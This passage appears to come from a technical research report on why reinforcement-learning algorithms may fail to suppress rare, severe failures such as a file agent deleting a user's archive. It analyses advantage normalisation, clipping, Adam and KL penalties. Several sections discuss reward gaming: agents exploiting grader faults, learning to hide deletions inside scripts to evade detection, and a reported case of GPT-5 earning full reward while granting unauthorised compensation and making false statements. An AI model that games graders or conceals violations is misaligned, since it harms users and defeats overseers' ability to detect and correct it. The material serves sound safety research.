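The calculations so far mostly treat the failure as separate from everything else the agent learns. The main objection is that the agent's behaviors share parameters, so ordinary training can make a failure less likely without ever sampling it.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans et al., 2025) identifies two ways training can indirectly lower a failure's probability. Training can raise the probability of other outputs, which leaves less for the failure because probabilities sum to one. It can also penalise similar outputs, which may make the failure less likely too.

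A first-order formula covers both. Let F be the failure and a an action that training samples. A small update on a changes the log-probability of F by about

η × (advantage of a) × ⟨∇ log π(F), ∇ log π(a)⟩

The last term is the inner product of the two actions' gradients, found by multiplying them parameter by parameter and adding the results. It is positive if changing the parameters to raise a's probability also raises F's. When a and F are the same action in the same situation, the formula gives the direct correction from sampling the failure.

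*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) derives this relation for a single training step, with a remainder that depends on the square of the learning rate. Adam, a common optimiser, scales each parameter's step separately, so the inner product must include the scaling factors. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) gives the reinforcement learning version, which sums the effects of all sampled outputs, each multiplied by its reward.

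The signs of the advantage and the inner product together determine whether the failure becomes more or less likely. The table gives plausible examples for the file agent.

| What training samples | Advantage | Inner product with deletion | Effect on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overwrites a file without checking the path | Negative | Positive | Less likely |
| The agent lists a folder's contents before cleaning it up | Positive | Negative | Less likely |
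| The agent formats its closing report well | Positive | Near zero | Almost none |
| The agent clears a whole folder to finish sooner | Positive | Positive | More likely |
| The agent misses a deadline because it stopped to ask the user | Negative | Negative | More likely |

Even a weak connection can matter because ordinary mistakes are much more common. Suppose the agent overwrites files in 1 of 100 episodes, with a severity of 1. Overwriting's inner product with deletion is 0.1, and deletion's inner product with itself is 1. Overwriting then contributes an average push against deletion of 0.01 × 1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Deletions occur in 1 of 10,000 episodes with a severity of 10, so they contribute 0.0001 × 10 × 1, which is also 0.001. If deletions become rarer, the push from overwriting continues as long as the agent still overwrites files.

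That help also fades as the agent stops making ordinary mistakes, because it has fewer of them to learn from. In the same model, training halves the overwriting rate in 1,000 updates. *Behavior Injection* (2025) derives a related limit for GRPO, under which a task has no influence on the model's performance on other tasks if all attempts at it succeed or all fail.

Shared parameters can also prevent training from eliminating the failure. If ordinary episodes pushed the model towards deletion with a strength of 0.001, they would exactly offset the direct penalty at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Training would lower the rate only to that level, and would raise it to that level if deletion had started out rarer. A tenfold increase in severity would lower this rate to 1 in 100,000, provided the algorithm applied the full penalty.

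### When the connection helps and when it harms

Tomihari's measurements suggest that connections between outputs are often strong. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of different samples was 0.61 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-3B. But high similarity does not ensure that the model learns the right distinction. One part of an update depends only on these similarities, and if none of them is negative, this part raises a rewarded token more than any other token in every context.

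For the file agent, this could mean that thousands of correct uses of a delete command make the agent more likely to use it on a folder where it does harm. Another part of the update changes the agent's representations, which can help it distinguish that folder from those where deleting is correct. Tomihari did not test rare failures, so the measurements don't show which effect would be larger.

Training that makes a common error less likely can also make a severe failure more likely, because probabilities must sum to one. As *R³L* (2026) explains, the probability taken from the error has to go to other outputs. Suppose the agent chooses a harmless but useless command half the time, and training eliminates it by lowering its score. If the other scores stay the same, the probability of every other action doubles, so a deletion goes from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. Training also lowers the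 deletion's own score, but in proportion to its tiny probability, so this direct correction is much weaker.

Penalising an unlikely output can have the opposite effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in a simplified model, where penalising an unlikely answer moves probability from other unlikely answers to the most likely one. This helps if the file agent's most likely action is safe. But if its most likely action on an unusual folder is to delete it, penalising a different, unlikely mistake there can make deletion more likely.

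Penalising a failure can also make correct behaviour that closely resembles it less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that, under GRPO, the probability of correct answers often rises very little and sometimes falls. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), this effect is stronger when the model gave the wrong answer a low probability and when the wrong and right answers have similar internal representations. A mistaken deletion meets both conditions if its command differs from a correct one by a single character in the path. Penalising it could make the agent less likely to carry out legitimate clean-ups.

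Existing experiments suggest that ordinary training generalises only partly. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, one humanoid still fell from some positions after training had corrected every fall it sampled. In a small language model experiment by Zhao and colleagues, RLOO and PPO quickly made bad outputs less likely but then made little further progress.

### Whether the agent already knows enough

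A broader version of the reply is that a capable agent will understand that wiping someone's archive is wrong, even if training never includes an example. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, suggested something similar in a comment on Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), a repost of the 2016 proposal. Shah thought that a corrigible agent, one that tries to help its overseers and accepts their corrections, would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice even if it had low capability. He supported research on training against catastrophes, but thought that corrigibility alone might be enough if such training proved too difficult or expensive.

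The argument assumes that the agent is already corrigible in the rare situations that matter. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that training against catastrophes may be necessary to make the agent corrigible. Without it, the agent could appear corrigible on the training inputs but pursue an unintended goal after release. Shah agreed that it made much more sense to see learning with catastrophes as necessary for corrigibility.

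The argument also depends on knowledge controlling every action. If the file agent would delete an archive because it lacks the knowledge to identify it, better general knowledge should help. But if it writes the correct path 9,999 times out of 10,000 and samples a wrong character once, it already has the necessary knowledge and instead needs a habit of checking its commands before running them.

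Ordinary episodes could teach that habit, since the agent can check a path in nearly every one. Whether they do depends on the reward. If checking prevents every deletion, it avoids an average penalty of p × D, or 0.001, per episode. If the grader deducts more than 0.001 for the extra command, and checking has no other benefit, a policy that skips the check gets a higher average return.

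## Checking what the algorithm does to a severe penalty

In the one-parameter model with a penalty of 10,000, a single sampled deletion cut the failure rate by 62%. That result assumed that the full penalty reached the parameter. In real training, the grader may have a lowest possible score, the algorithm may rescale the advantage or stop applying it, and the optimiser may rescale the gradient again. After some of these steps, a penalty of 10,000 has the same effect as a penalty of 10, so a developer who plans to raise the penalty should first check that these steps will preserve the increase.

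### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation of the returns in its group. Suppose one of G attempts at a task deletes the user's files and the others all earn R. The mean is R − D/G, so the deletion lies D(G − 1)/G below it and every other attempt lies D/G above it. The standard deviation works out as D√(G − 1)/G. When GRPO divides by it, D cancels:

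advantage of the deletion = −√(G − 1)

advantage of each other attempt = 1/√(G − 1)

With eight attempts, the deletion gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, however severe the penalty. A spelling mistake penalized by 0.01 also gets −2.65 if the other seven attempts are equal. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards.

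In the one-parameter model, with the same settings as before, each sampled deletion now cuts the failure rate by 0.026%, whether D is 10 or 10,000.

Rewards within a group usually vary more than this. Suppose five of the eight attempts complete the task and get a reward of 1, two leave it unfinished and get 0, and one completes it but deletes the user's files and gets 1 − D.

| Severity | Advantage of the deletion | Advantage of an unfinished task | Advantage of a completed task |
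|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.29 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| 10 | −2.62 | +0.15 | +0.46 |
| 10,000 | −2.65 | +0.38 | +0.38 |

At a severity of 1, the deletion gets the same advantage as an unfinished task. At 10, it gets nearly the largest negative advantage possible in a group of eight, and unfinished attempts get a positive advantage. Raising the severity to 10,000 barely makes the deletion's advantage more negative, but it makes the advantages of finished and unfinished attempts nearly equal.

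Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The deletion's advantage in the uniform group is then −D(G − 1)/G, or −8.75 at D = 10, and its magnitude grows in proportion to the severity. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that subtracting the group mean gives RLOO's leave-one-out advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G, a constant that the learning rate can absorb. RLOO's advantage is therefore also proportional to the severity.

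Dropping the division can weaken the correction. With a single failure among eight pass-or-fail scores, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the advantage. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that removing the division shrinks the advantage nearly threefold for groups of eight and up to tenfold for groups of 64 to 128. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats this amplification as a flaw, because tasks that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails get larger advantages than evenly split ones. But the amplification helps correct a rare failure when the penalty is small. In a group of eight where the other seven scores are equal, the division enlarges penalties below about 3 and shrinks those above it. A developer whose grader gives a deletion 0 and everything else 1 would therefore weaken the correction by switching to Dr. GRPO without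 also raising the penalty.

In very large groups with pass-or-fail scores, standardisation also makes the learning signal fade much more slowly as failures become rarer, because the average update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) rather than p(1 − p). But the groups must be large enough to contain failures regularly. By Bay and Yearick's formula, getting 90% of this larger signal at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take at least 12,500 attempts at each task, and they warn that the formula understates the requirement at extreme rates. With eight attempts, the file agent gets under 3% of the larger signal.

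### Groups in which every attempt gets the same score

If every task has the same 1 in 10,000 risk of a deletion, then 99.92% of groups of eight contain no deletion and so give no direct information about the penalty. Bay and Yearick call a group silent if all its scores are the same. For pass-or-fail scores, the probability of this is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, where p is the probability of passing and G is the group size. They calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be silent on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured solve rates.

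A group also provides no training signal when every attempt fails equally. Suppose the unusual folder name makes the agent delete files 99% of the time. When a task with that name comes up, there is a 92% chance that all eight attempts delete files. Each attempt then scores −9, so the group mean is −9 and every advantage is zero. This happens however severe the penalty is, and whether or not the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. It also happens in RLOO, because the other seven attempts also average −9. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples replacements. A developer could therefore find eight severe penalties in the training log and wrongly assume that the algorithm had acted on them.

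Small reward differences within the group can make things worse. If one of the eight deletions receives an extra 0.01 in reward for a neater closing report, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38, so the update makes that deletion more likely.

A baseline that does not come from attempts at the same task avoids this problem. All eight deletions have large negative advantages when the baseline is the average return of the whole batch. The second network that PPO uses as a baseline has the same effect until it learns to predict a low return for that folder name. Even with such a baseline, the correction is slow at first, as it is for any action that the agent takes almost every time.

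### Bounded graders and clipped rewards

A grader's score range can reduce a failure's severity before the algorithm calculates any advantage. If scores run from 0 to 1, severity cannot exceed 1. Yang, Luo and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with scores of 0 or 1, and on logic puzzles with scores from −3 to 3, in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025). Those ranges suit their tasks, but a file agent trained with the puzzle grader's range could lose at most 6 points for wiping an archive.

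Some training code clips rewards to a fixed range to keep a few extreme scores from dominating the updates. Suppose a completed task earns 1, a deletion lowers the return to −9, and the code clips rewards at −1. The effective severity falls from 10 to 2. Halving the failure rate in the one-parameter model then takes about 3,550 sampled deletions instead of 710. Increasing the original penalty does not help, because the code still clips it to −1.

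A sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, has a similar effect with no visible cut-off. It turns a score of 1 into 0.73, a score of 0 into 0.5 and a score of −9 into 0.0001. Completing the task without a deletion then scores only 0.73 more than completing it with one. If the developer changes the −9 to −9,999, the difference is still 0.73.

The developer therefore needs to measure D on the number that enters the advantage calculation, since the scale in the grader's instructions may be quite different. If episodes have several reward components, the developer should also check whether the code clips each component or their sum. Clipping the sum can completely hide the deletion penalty in an episode where other components have already brought the reward to the lower limit.

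### Clipping the probability ratio

PPO and GRPO compute the ratio of each sampled token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated the batch. This ratio starts at 1. If the token has a negative advantage and the ratio falls below 1 − ε, the token's gradient becomes zero. With the common setting ε = 0.2, they stop penalising a token once its probability has fallen by 20%.

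This limit matters only if training takes more than one gradient step between rounds of sampling. On the first step every ratio is 1, so nothing is clipped. *DeepSeekMath* makes one update per batch, so its training never reaches the limit. By later steps the policy has changed, so they can reach the limit whether they reuse the same episodes or work through different parts of the batch. The deletion may first come up on the tenth step, after updates from other episodes have lowered its probability by more than 20%, so its own penalty has no effect in that step.

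Consider an idealised case in which one token decides whether the agent deletes the files, and training on each sampled deletion lowers that token's probability by exactly 20%. Going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million takes 21 sampled deletions, because 0.8²¹ is just under 0.01. The expected number of episodes is the sum of the waiting times:

10,000 × (1 + 1.25 + 1.25² + … + 1.25²⁰) ≈ 4.3 million

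That is about 4,200 updates, or four times the length of the file agent's training run. The first deletion takes 10,000 episodes on average to appear, and the last takes about 870,000. Another hundredfold reduction would again take 21 deletions, but those would take 430 million episodes to appear.

These figures are more optimistic than the 0.1% cut per deletion in the earlier model. They show what training could achieve if the severity, learning rate and number of passes were always enough to reach the limit. Once training reaches the limit, extra severity has little effect.

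However, clipping removes the gradient only after the ratio has left the permitted range, so one very large step can change the probability by well over 20%. Clipping also applies to each token separately, so if a deletion depends on three unlikely tokens in a row and each becomes 20% less likely, the probability of the whole sequence falls by about half.

### Gradient clipping and Adam

Training code often limits the length, or norm, of a batch's gradient by scaling down the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, the ordinary episodes contribute a gradient of length 0.5, and the deletion's log-probability gradient has length 10 and points in an unrelated direction. If the deletion has severity D and the batch contains 1,024 episodes, the deletion contributes a gradient of length 10D/1,024.

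| Severity | Deletion's part before clipping | Deletion's part after clipping | Ordinary part after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 977 | 1.0 | 0.0005 |

Clipping leaves the penalty of 10 unchanged. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to 100,000 doesn't change the deletion's part of the update, but it removes nearly everything the agent would have learned from the rest of the batch.

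The optimiser then turns the gradient into a change in the parameters. Most language model training uses Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) or a close variant. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, the average gradient, and v, the average squared gradient. Each step is the learning rate multiplied by m/√v. If all gradients become 1,000 times larger, m and √v both grow by a factor of 1,000, so the step stays the same.

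Suppose a parameter affects only deletions and has had zero gradient for thousands of updates. Then a deletion produces a gradient g. With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m becomes 0.1g and v becomes 0.001g². The step is

0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.2 learning rates

for any severity. Gradient clipping makes no difference to it either, because the scaling cancels in the same way.

The parameter continues to move after that because, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) notes, Adam keeps applying updates between non-zero gradients. The average m falls by a tenth at each update while v hardly changes, so the steps add up to about 32 learning rates in all. If deletions arrived every 100 updates, v would stay higher and each deletion would move the parameter by about 10 learning rates. Adam therefore gives each example of a failure more weight when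 the failure is rarer, which partly offsets the failure's rarity.

Few parameters in a real network affect only deletions. Where ordinary episodes also produce gradients, v is already above zero when the deletion arrives, and severity matters up to a point. The first step due to the deletion is then approximately:

| Size of the deletion's gradient relative to the usual gradient | First step, in learning rates |
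|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Once a penalty's gradient is about 100 times the usual size, a larger penalty adds almost nothing to the correction but slows later learning. A gradient 1,000 times the usual size makes √v about 32 times larger, so ordinary steps on that parameter become about 32 times smaller. Because v decays by only 0.1% per update, those steps are still about 19 times smaller than usual after 1,000 updates, the length of the file agent's whole run.

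Rounding can also hide a correction. Many systems store the parameters in high precision but run the model on a copy rounded to BF16, a 16-bit number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) derives that a single step with these Adam settings can change a parameter by at most 10 times the learning rate, and finds that most one-step updates disappear in the rounding. For example, BF16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of one in a million, a step of 3.2 times the learning rate covers under 3% of that gap, so it usually leaves the rounded parameter unchanged. The high-precision copy keeps the change, and later steps can add to it.

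A single step can still matter, because a model has billions of parameters and small changes to many of them can substantially alter the probability of one token. But the limit on that change doesn't rise with the severity of the penalty.

### What the KL penalty prevents

A KL penalty subtracts β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, measured in units called nats, from the expected return. The developer chooses the coefficient β. The best policy under this combined objective multiplies the reference probability of each outcome by e^(return/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. For a rare failure this gives

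lowest attainable failure rate ≈ reference rate × e^(−D/β)

If the reference model deletes files in 1 of 10,000 episodes and D = 1, the lowest rate is 1 in 220 million with β = 0.1 and 1 in 27,000 with β = 1. With Yang and colleagues' coefficient of 0.001, the formula gives a rate too low to have any practical meaning. A small β therefore allows a large correction, provided that D is the severity after all clipping and rescaling.

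The usual GRPO code has a higher floor because it estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. In the gradient that Yang and colleagues derive, the KL term adds

β × (reference probability / current probability − 1)

to the advantage of each sampled token. As the deletion becomes rarer, this addition grows and pushes its probability back up. It cancels an advantage of −2.65 when the deletion is about 2,650 times rarer than in the reference model, if β = 0.001. From a reference rate of 1 in 10,000, the floor is then about 1 in 26 million. With β = 0.1, it is about 1 in 275,000. These figures assume that a single token decides the outcome and that training takes one step per batch.

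The KL penalty does much less to stop a rare failure from becoming more common. Suppose side effects of ordinary training raise the deletion rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The divergence is

0.0001 × ln(100) − 0.0001 ≈ 0.0004 nats

where the subtracted term comes from the slightly lower probability of a safe episode. With β = 0.1, this hundredfold rise costs the policy about 0.00004 in reward. Any shortcut that improves the average return by more than that is worth taking as far as the KL penalty is concerned. The deletion penalty costs far more, 0.001 at D = 10, but it acts only on sampled deletions that the grader notices. A developer who monitors the total divergence would not see a change of 0.0004 nats either.

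*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general result about the same weakness. It examines whether a KL penalty prevents a policy from exploiting the error in a grader's scores, where each score equals the output's true value plus an error. The penalty may fail if the scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extremely high scores falls more slowly than any exponential. For any target score and any limit on the divergence, however small, some policy then exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

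The proof raises the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t. This adds about c to the average score, because an event worth at least t now happens a fraction c/t of the time. The resulting divergence is roughly α log(α/q), where q is the event's old probability and α = c/t is its new one. If the tail is heavy, this divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

Suppose the file agent exploits a fault in the grader in one episode in a million, receiving a score of 10,000 while destroying the user's files. Raising the frequency to 1 in 10,000 adds about 1 to the average score, as much as completing every task instead of none. It adds the same 0.0004 nats to the KL divergence from the reference model. In 9,999 of 10,000 episodes, the agent would behave as the reference model does.

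The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Policy gradient training would first have to sample the exploit. It would then reinforce the exploit strongly unless the algorithm limited the advantage. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, using up to 30,000 sampled sequences per test and a search for high-scoring text. Producing the best text from that search 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the reward by less than 0.03. They caution that errors in future reward models could be heavy-tailed.

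The suggested remedy is a bounded or light-tailed reward. A bound in both directions would conflict with the need for a severe deletion penalty, but the theorem concerns very high scores, so a developer can cap high scores and leave low scores unbounded. The grader could still mistakenly give a harmless episode a score of −10,000.

### Evidence on low-probability tokens

Yang and colleagues found that unlikely tokens affected training more than likely ones, almost the opposite of the natural worry that common tokens drown out rare ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M with GRPO on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and grouped the sampled tokens by probability. Tokens with probabilities below 25% produced much larger gradients than those above 75%. Updating only the unlikely group changed the model in nearly the same way as updating on all tokens. The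 probabilities of tokens above 75% changed more when the update left those tokens out than when it used only them.

They trace this to the softmax function, which makes a token's gradient roughly proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. The one-parameter model has the same property. So once training samples the deletion, its rarity does not weaken the update.

Yang and colleagues regard the dominance of unlikely tokens as a problem, because fewer than half of the very likely tokens with positive advantages became more likely after an update. They propose either giving unlikely tokens less weight or updating them separately, before the likely ones. Combining the two remedies improved GRPO's results on the puzzles by 46.2% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, each remedy alone raised average accuracy by about one percentage point or less. The weighting they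 used for the puzzles cuts the advantage of a token with a probability near zero by 30%, so it would also cut the deletion penalty by 30%.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (June 2026), an analysis of GRPO, finds that this dominance depends on the number of updates per batch. The experiments used either 2 or 16 updates per batch to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, questions about tables, and Countdown, a number puzzle.

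With few updates per batch, unlikely tokens dominated the gradient. In one measurement, the gradient from tokens with probabilities below 20% was about four times as long as the full gradient, while the gradient from tokens above 80% was half as long. A part can be longer than the whole because the contributions of different tokens partly cancel. With heavy reuse of the batch, the pattern reversed. On mathematics, clipping removed 35–50% of tokens with probabilities below 40%, but only 5–15% of those above 80%.

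The same change in a token's score changes the ratio much more if the token is unlikely. Lowering the score by 0.25 reduces a probability of 1 in 10,000 to 78% of its old value, which is outside the usual 20% limit, but reduces a probability of 99% only to 99.7% of its old value. Clipping therefore affects unlikely tokens first. If a deletion is clipped, training may simply have already made the 20% correction for that batch. It is more worrying if updates from other episodes lowered the deletion's probability, because those updates may have nothing to do with the harm and later ones may reverse the change.

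Removing the limit altogether is not a good solution, because without clipping the gradient in the same analysis became about 200 times longer and changed direction by about 51 degrees. The alternative proposed there is to set wider limits for groups of tokens whose ratios vary more, which kept clipping below 20% in every group. With 16 updates per batch, the wider limits raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 36.0 to 38.7.

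Both studies used reasoning tasks, and neither measured whether a rare, severe failure became less common. Their lowest-probability groups include tokens with probabilities up to 20% or more, so a token with a one-in-10,000 chance of being sampled is an extreme case. The formula for a single token's gradient should still hold for such a token, but the measured clipping rates may not apply.

### Settings to inspect

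- **Reward range.** Record the lowest reward that can reach the advantage calculation, after any clipping or sigmoid, and recalculate D from it.
- **Advantage calculation.** Check whether the code divides by a standard deviation. If it does, work out the largest possible negative advantage, √(G − 1) for groups of G.
- **Groups with equal scores.** Count the groups in which every attempt fails severely, and check whether the code discards them or gives them zero advantage.
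- **Updates per batch.** If there is more than one, log how often ratio clipping removes the gradient from tokens in failed episodes.
- **Gradient threshold and optimiser.** Log the gradient norm before and after clipping, and note Adam's β₁ and β₂, the learning rate and the numerical precision.
- **KL penalty.** Note β, the reference model's own failure rate, and whether the code estimates the divergence from sampled tokens.
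- **The combined effect.** Take a batch that contains a deletion and run the update on two copies of the model, once with D = 10 and once with D = 1,000. Compare how much the deletion's log-probability changes. If the two results are nearly the same, some component is removing the extra severity.

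## Finding the action at fault in a failed episode

Even when the full penalty reaches the parameters, the update still has to lower the probability of the action that caused the failure. If one of the file agent's 40 commands deletes the user's files, whole-episode training also penalises the 39 harmless commands. Credit assignment means working out which actions in an episode caused its return.

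Finding the action at fault gets harder as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the subject, puts typical agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns. In a long episode, one wrong tool call at turn 3 causes dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty. The first mistake also often comes late. *InT* (2026) found that more than 60% of first errors in failed attempts at reasoning problems came after the 50th step.

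### How many failures it takes for misplaced blame to cancel

Over many episodes, the penalties on actions that didn't cause the failure cancel out. Suppose the agent can list a folder by name or by date, and the choice doesn't affect whether it deletes anything. It lists by name with probability q, whether or not the episode fails. In a share q of the failures, the penalty lowers the score for listing by name by an amount proportional to 1 − q. In the rest, the penalty falls on listing by date, which raises the score for listing by name by an amount proportional to q. Averaged over all failures, the decrease and the increase are both proportional to q(1 − q), so they cancel. Every failure includes the deletion, so the penalties on it add up.

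With only a few failures, the cancellation is incomplete, and harmless choices become more or less likely by chance. This random error is credit assignment variance. To see how large it is, suppose each of the forty commands involves five two-way decisions, each with its own parameter. One of the 200 decisions is at fault, and in each of the other 199 the agent makes its usual choice with probability q.

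Count the effect of one penalty on the faulty decision as 1. After n failures, the intended change is n. Each blameless parameter has moved by a random amount with variance n·q(1 − q), so the 199 accidental changes have a combined length of √(199·n·q(1 − q)). The intended and accidental changes are the same size when

n = 199 · q(1 − q)

| Probability of the usual choice (q) | Accidental change after one failure (intended change = 1) | Failures until the two are equal | Episodes needed at 1 failure in 10,000 |
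|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 50 | 500,000 |
| 0.95 | 3.1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 2 | 20,000 |

The file agent's run contains about 102 deletions, which passes all three thresholds. If the failure rate were one in a million, the run would contain about one deletion, and the accidental changes would be larger than the intended change in every row.

The last row is probably closest to a pretrained language model, which assigns high probability to most of its choices. At q = 0.99, the agent makes about two unusual choices per episode, and each receives almost as strong a penalty as the deletion. If one of those choices was to make a backup copy or ask the user a question, a single failure makes that precaution less likely.

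The calculation compares total sizes. For any one blameless decision, the accidental change is smaller than the intended one from the start. It also makes three assumptions:

- **The blameless decisions are independent of each other and of the failure.** Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, points out that when the gradients of different tokens are correlated, the variance can grow with the square of the episode's length. If all 199 decisions went the same way together and shared one parameter, the 50 failures in the first row would become about 9,900. A choice that makes deletion more likely, such as starting a clean-up nobody asked for, is not blameless, and its penalties rightly add up.
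- **Only failed episodes add noise.** If the agent completes 70% of its tasks and D = 10, ordinary episodes add about 21 times as much variance as the deletions do. The first row then rises to about 1,100 failures, or 11 million episodes. A larger penalty helps here if the algorithm preserves it: at D = 1,000, ordinary episodes add only 0.2%.
- **The policy stays fixed.** In real training, each update changes q and the failure rate.

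### Side effects on good responses

*On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* measured how much GRPO's penalties for wrong answers limit the increase in the probability of right ones. For each mathematics question with both right and wrong answers among eight attempts, the researchers made one GRPO update on that question alone, always starting from the same model, and recorded the change in the log-probability of the right answers. They then repeated the update with all negative advantages set to zero. The log-probability of the right answers rose substantially more without the penalties, often several times as much.

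The smallest gains came on questions where the answers marked wrong were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. Such answers share most of their steps with the correct ones, so the penalty falls on good steps too. The researchers reduced the penalty on the tokens where it did most to make correct answers less likely, which improved results for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

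Removing the penalties altogether lowered average performance by 1.3%. Removing them would hurt the file agent much more, because nearly all of its direct correction comes from penalised deletions.

The damage can build up when an agent acts over several turns. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* tracked a 3-billion-parameter model as it learned to answer questions with a search engine. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of the wrong episodes retrieved the same documents as a search in a correct episode. Training penalised those searches anyway, and the probability of the first action fell faster than that of the second. After about step 120, the probability of correct responses dropped sharply, the gradients grew, and the model began to produce nonsense. A correction that applies only when a response action becomes less likely prevented the collapse.

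Wrong answers were common in that experiment. A few deletions among a million episodes are unlikely to cause a collapse on their own. But a developer who adds many more deletions to the training data should watch for the same decline in good actions.

### When breaking a rule earns a good score

A single score can also hide a violation completely. Suppose that obeying a rule gives the agent a 0.4 chance of completing its task, and breaking the rule raises that chance to 1.0. The grader detects half of the violations. Breaking the rule gains 0.6 on average and costs half the penalty, so the break-even penalty is

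0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2

With any smaller penalty, training reinforces the violation. A grader that gives 0 to every detected violation penalises too little, because it removes only the 1 that the agent would have earned for the task. Violations then earn 0.5 on average, while obedience earns 0.4. The penalty has to exceed 12 if the grader detects only 5% of violations, and 60 if it detects only 1%. Any reward clipping and GRPO's standardisation must not shrink the penalty below these thresholds.

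This calculation assumes that detection is random, as it would be with spot checks. Suppose instead that the grader detects every deletion typed as a command and misses every deletion inside a script. The policy can learn to treat these as different actions. Training then discourages the typed deletions and reinforces the scripted ones, however large the penalty. The grader ends up detecting a smaller share of violations, so a detection rate measured before training becomes an overestimate.

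An episode can earn full reward despite a violation. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examined 32 episodes in which GPT-5 earned the maximum reward on airline tasks but a judge model flagged a breach of procedure. Review confirmed 30 of the 32 breaches. Some involved compensation that the airline's policy did not allow, and others false statements about cancellation rules. Training on those rewards would reinforce the breach along with the rest of the episode.

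*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues that a tool call that succeeds while violating policy is more dangerous than one that fails with an error, because the agent receives no corrective signal. It recommends gates, ordinary code that blocks a forbidden call before it runs. A gate works only if the code can detect from the current state that the call breaks a rule. When it can, the developer can also use the blocked call as a reliable, immediate signal for a penalty during training.

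Some harm appears only after the episode ends. The file agent might delete a backup that nobody needs until a disk fails a month later. The grader has already scored the episode by then, so it can't detect the harm, and increasing the penalty won't help. The developer could end each episode by trying to restore the files from backup, or penalise the deletion of any backup whether or not harm follows. Waiting for the real outcome is less practical, because an on-policy algorithm will have discarded the episode by then.

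### Narrowing the blame without reruns

The simplest remedy is to multiply each action's gradient by the sum of only the rewards that follow it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. If a monitor records −10 at the moment the files disappear, the commands after that moment receive no penalty. If the fault is halfway through the 200 decisions, about half as many harmless decisions are penalized, so the number of failures needed also halves.

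Crediting each action only with later rewards takes almost no extra computation, but it needs a monitor that detects the deletion when it happens. As Jang explains, if the only reward is one score at the end, every action has the same later reward and the update does not change.

A learned critic, such as PPO's second network, can in principle avoid penalizing the earlier commands too. In the simplest version, an action's advantage is the reward it receives plus the change in the critic's predicted return. With a perfect critic and D = 10, the prediction would fall by 10 at the deletion and stay constant elsewhere.

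The critic learns from the same episodes as the policy, and only about 1 in 10,000 of them contains a deletion. If its predicted score does not fall when the files are deleted, the drop appears only when the final score arrives, and training penalizes the closing report rather than the deletion.

Critics can be unreliable even when failures are common. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested PPO's critic on mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, estimating the true chance of success at each step from 256 continuations. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. The share of variance explained, a standard measure of critic quality, was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks and did not reveal the problem. The critic also doubled the GPU memory needed for training.

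Step-level graders judge each action separately, usually with another model, so they can provide a training signal even when every attempt in a group fails. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), eight attempts at a simulated household task all failed. The grader still gave high scores to useful steps, such as opening the fridge or picking up a potato, and scores near zero to attempts that did nothing.

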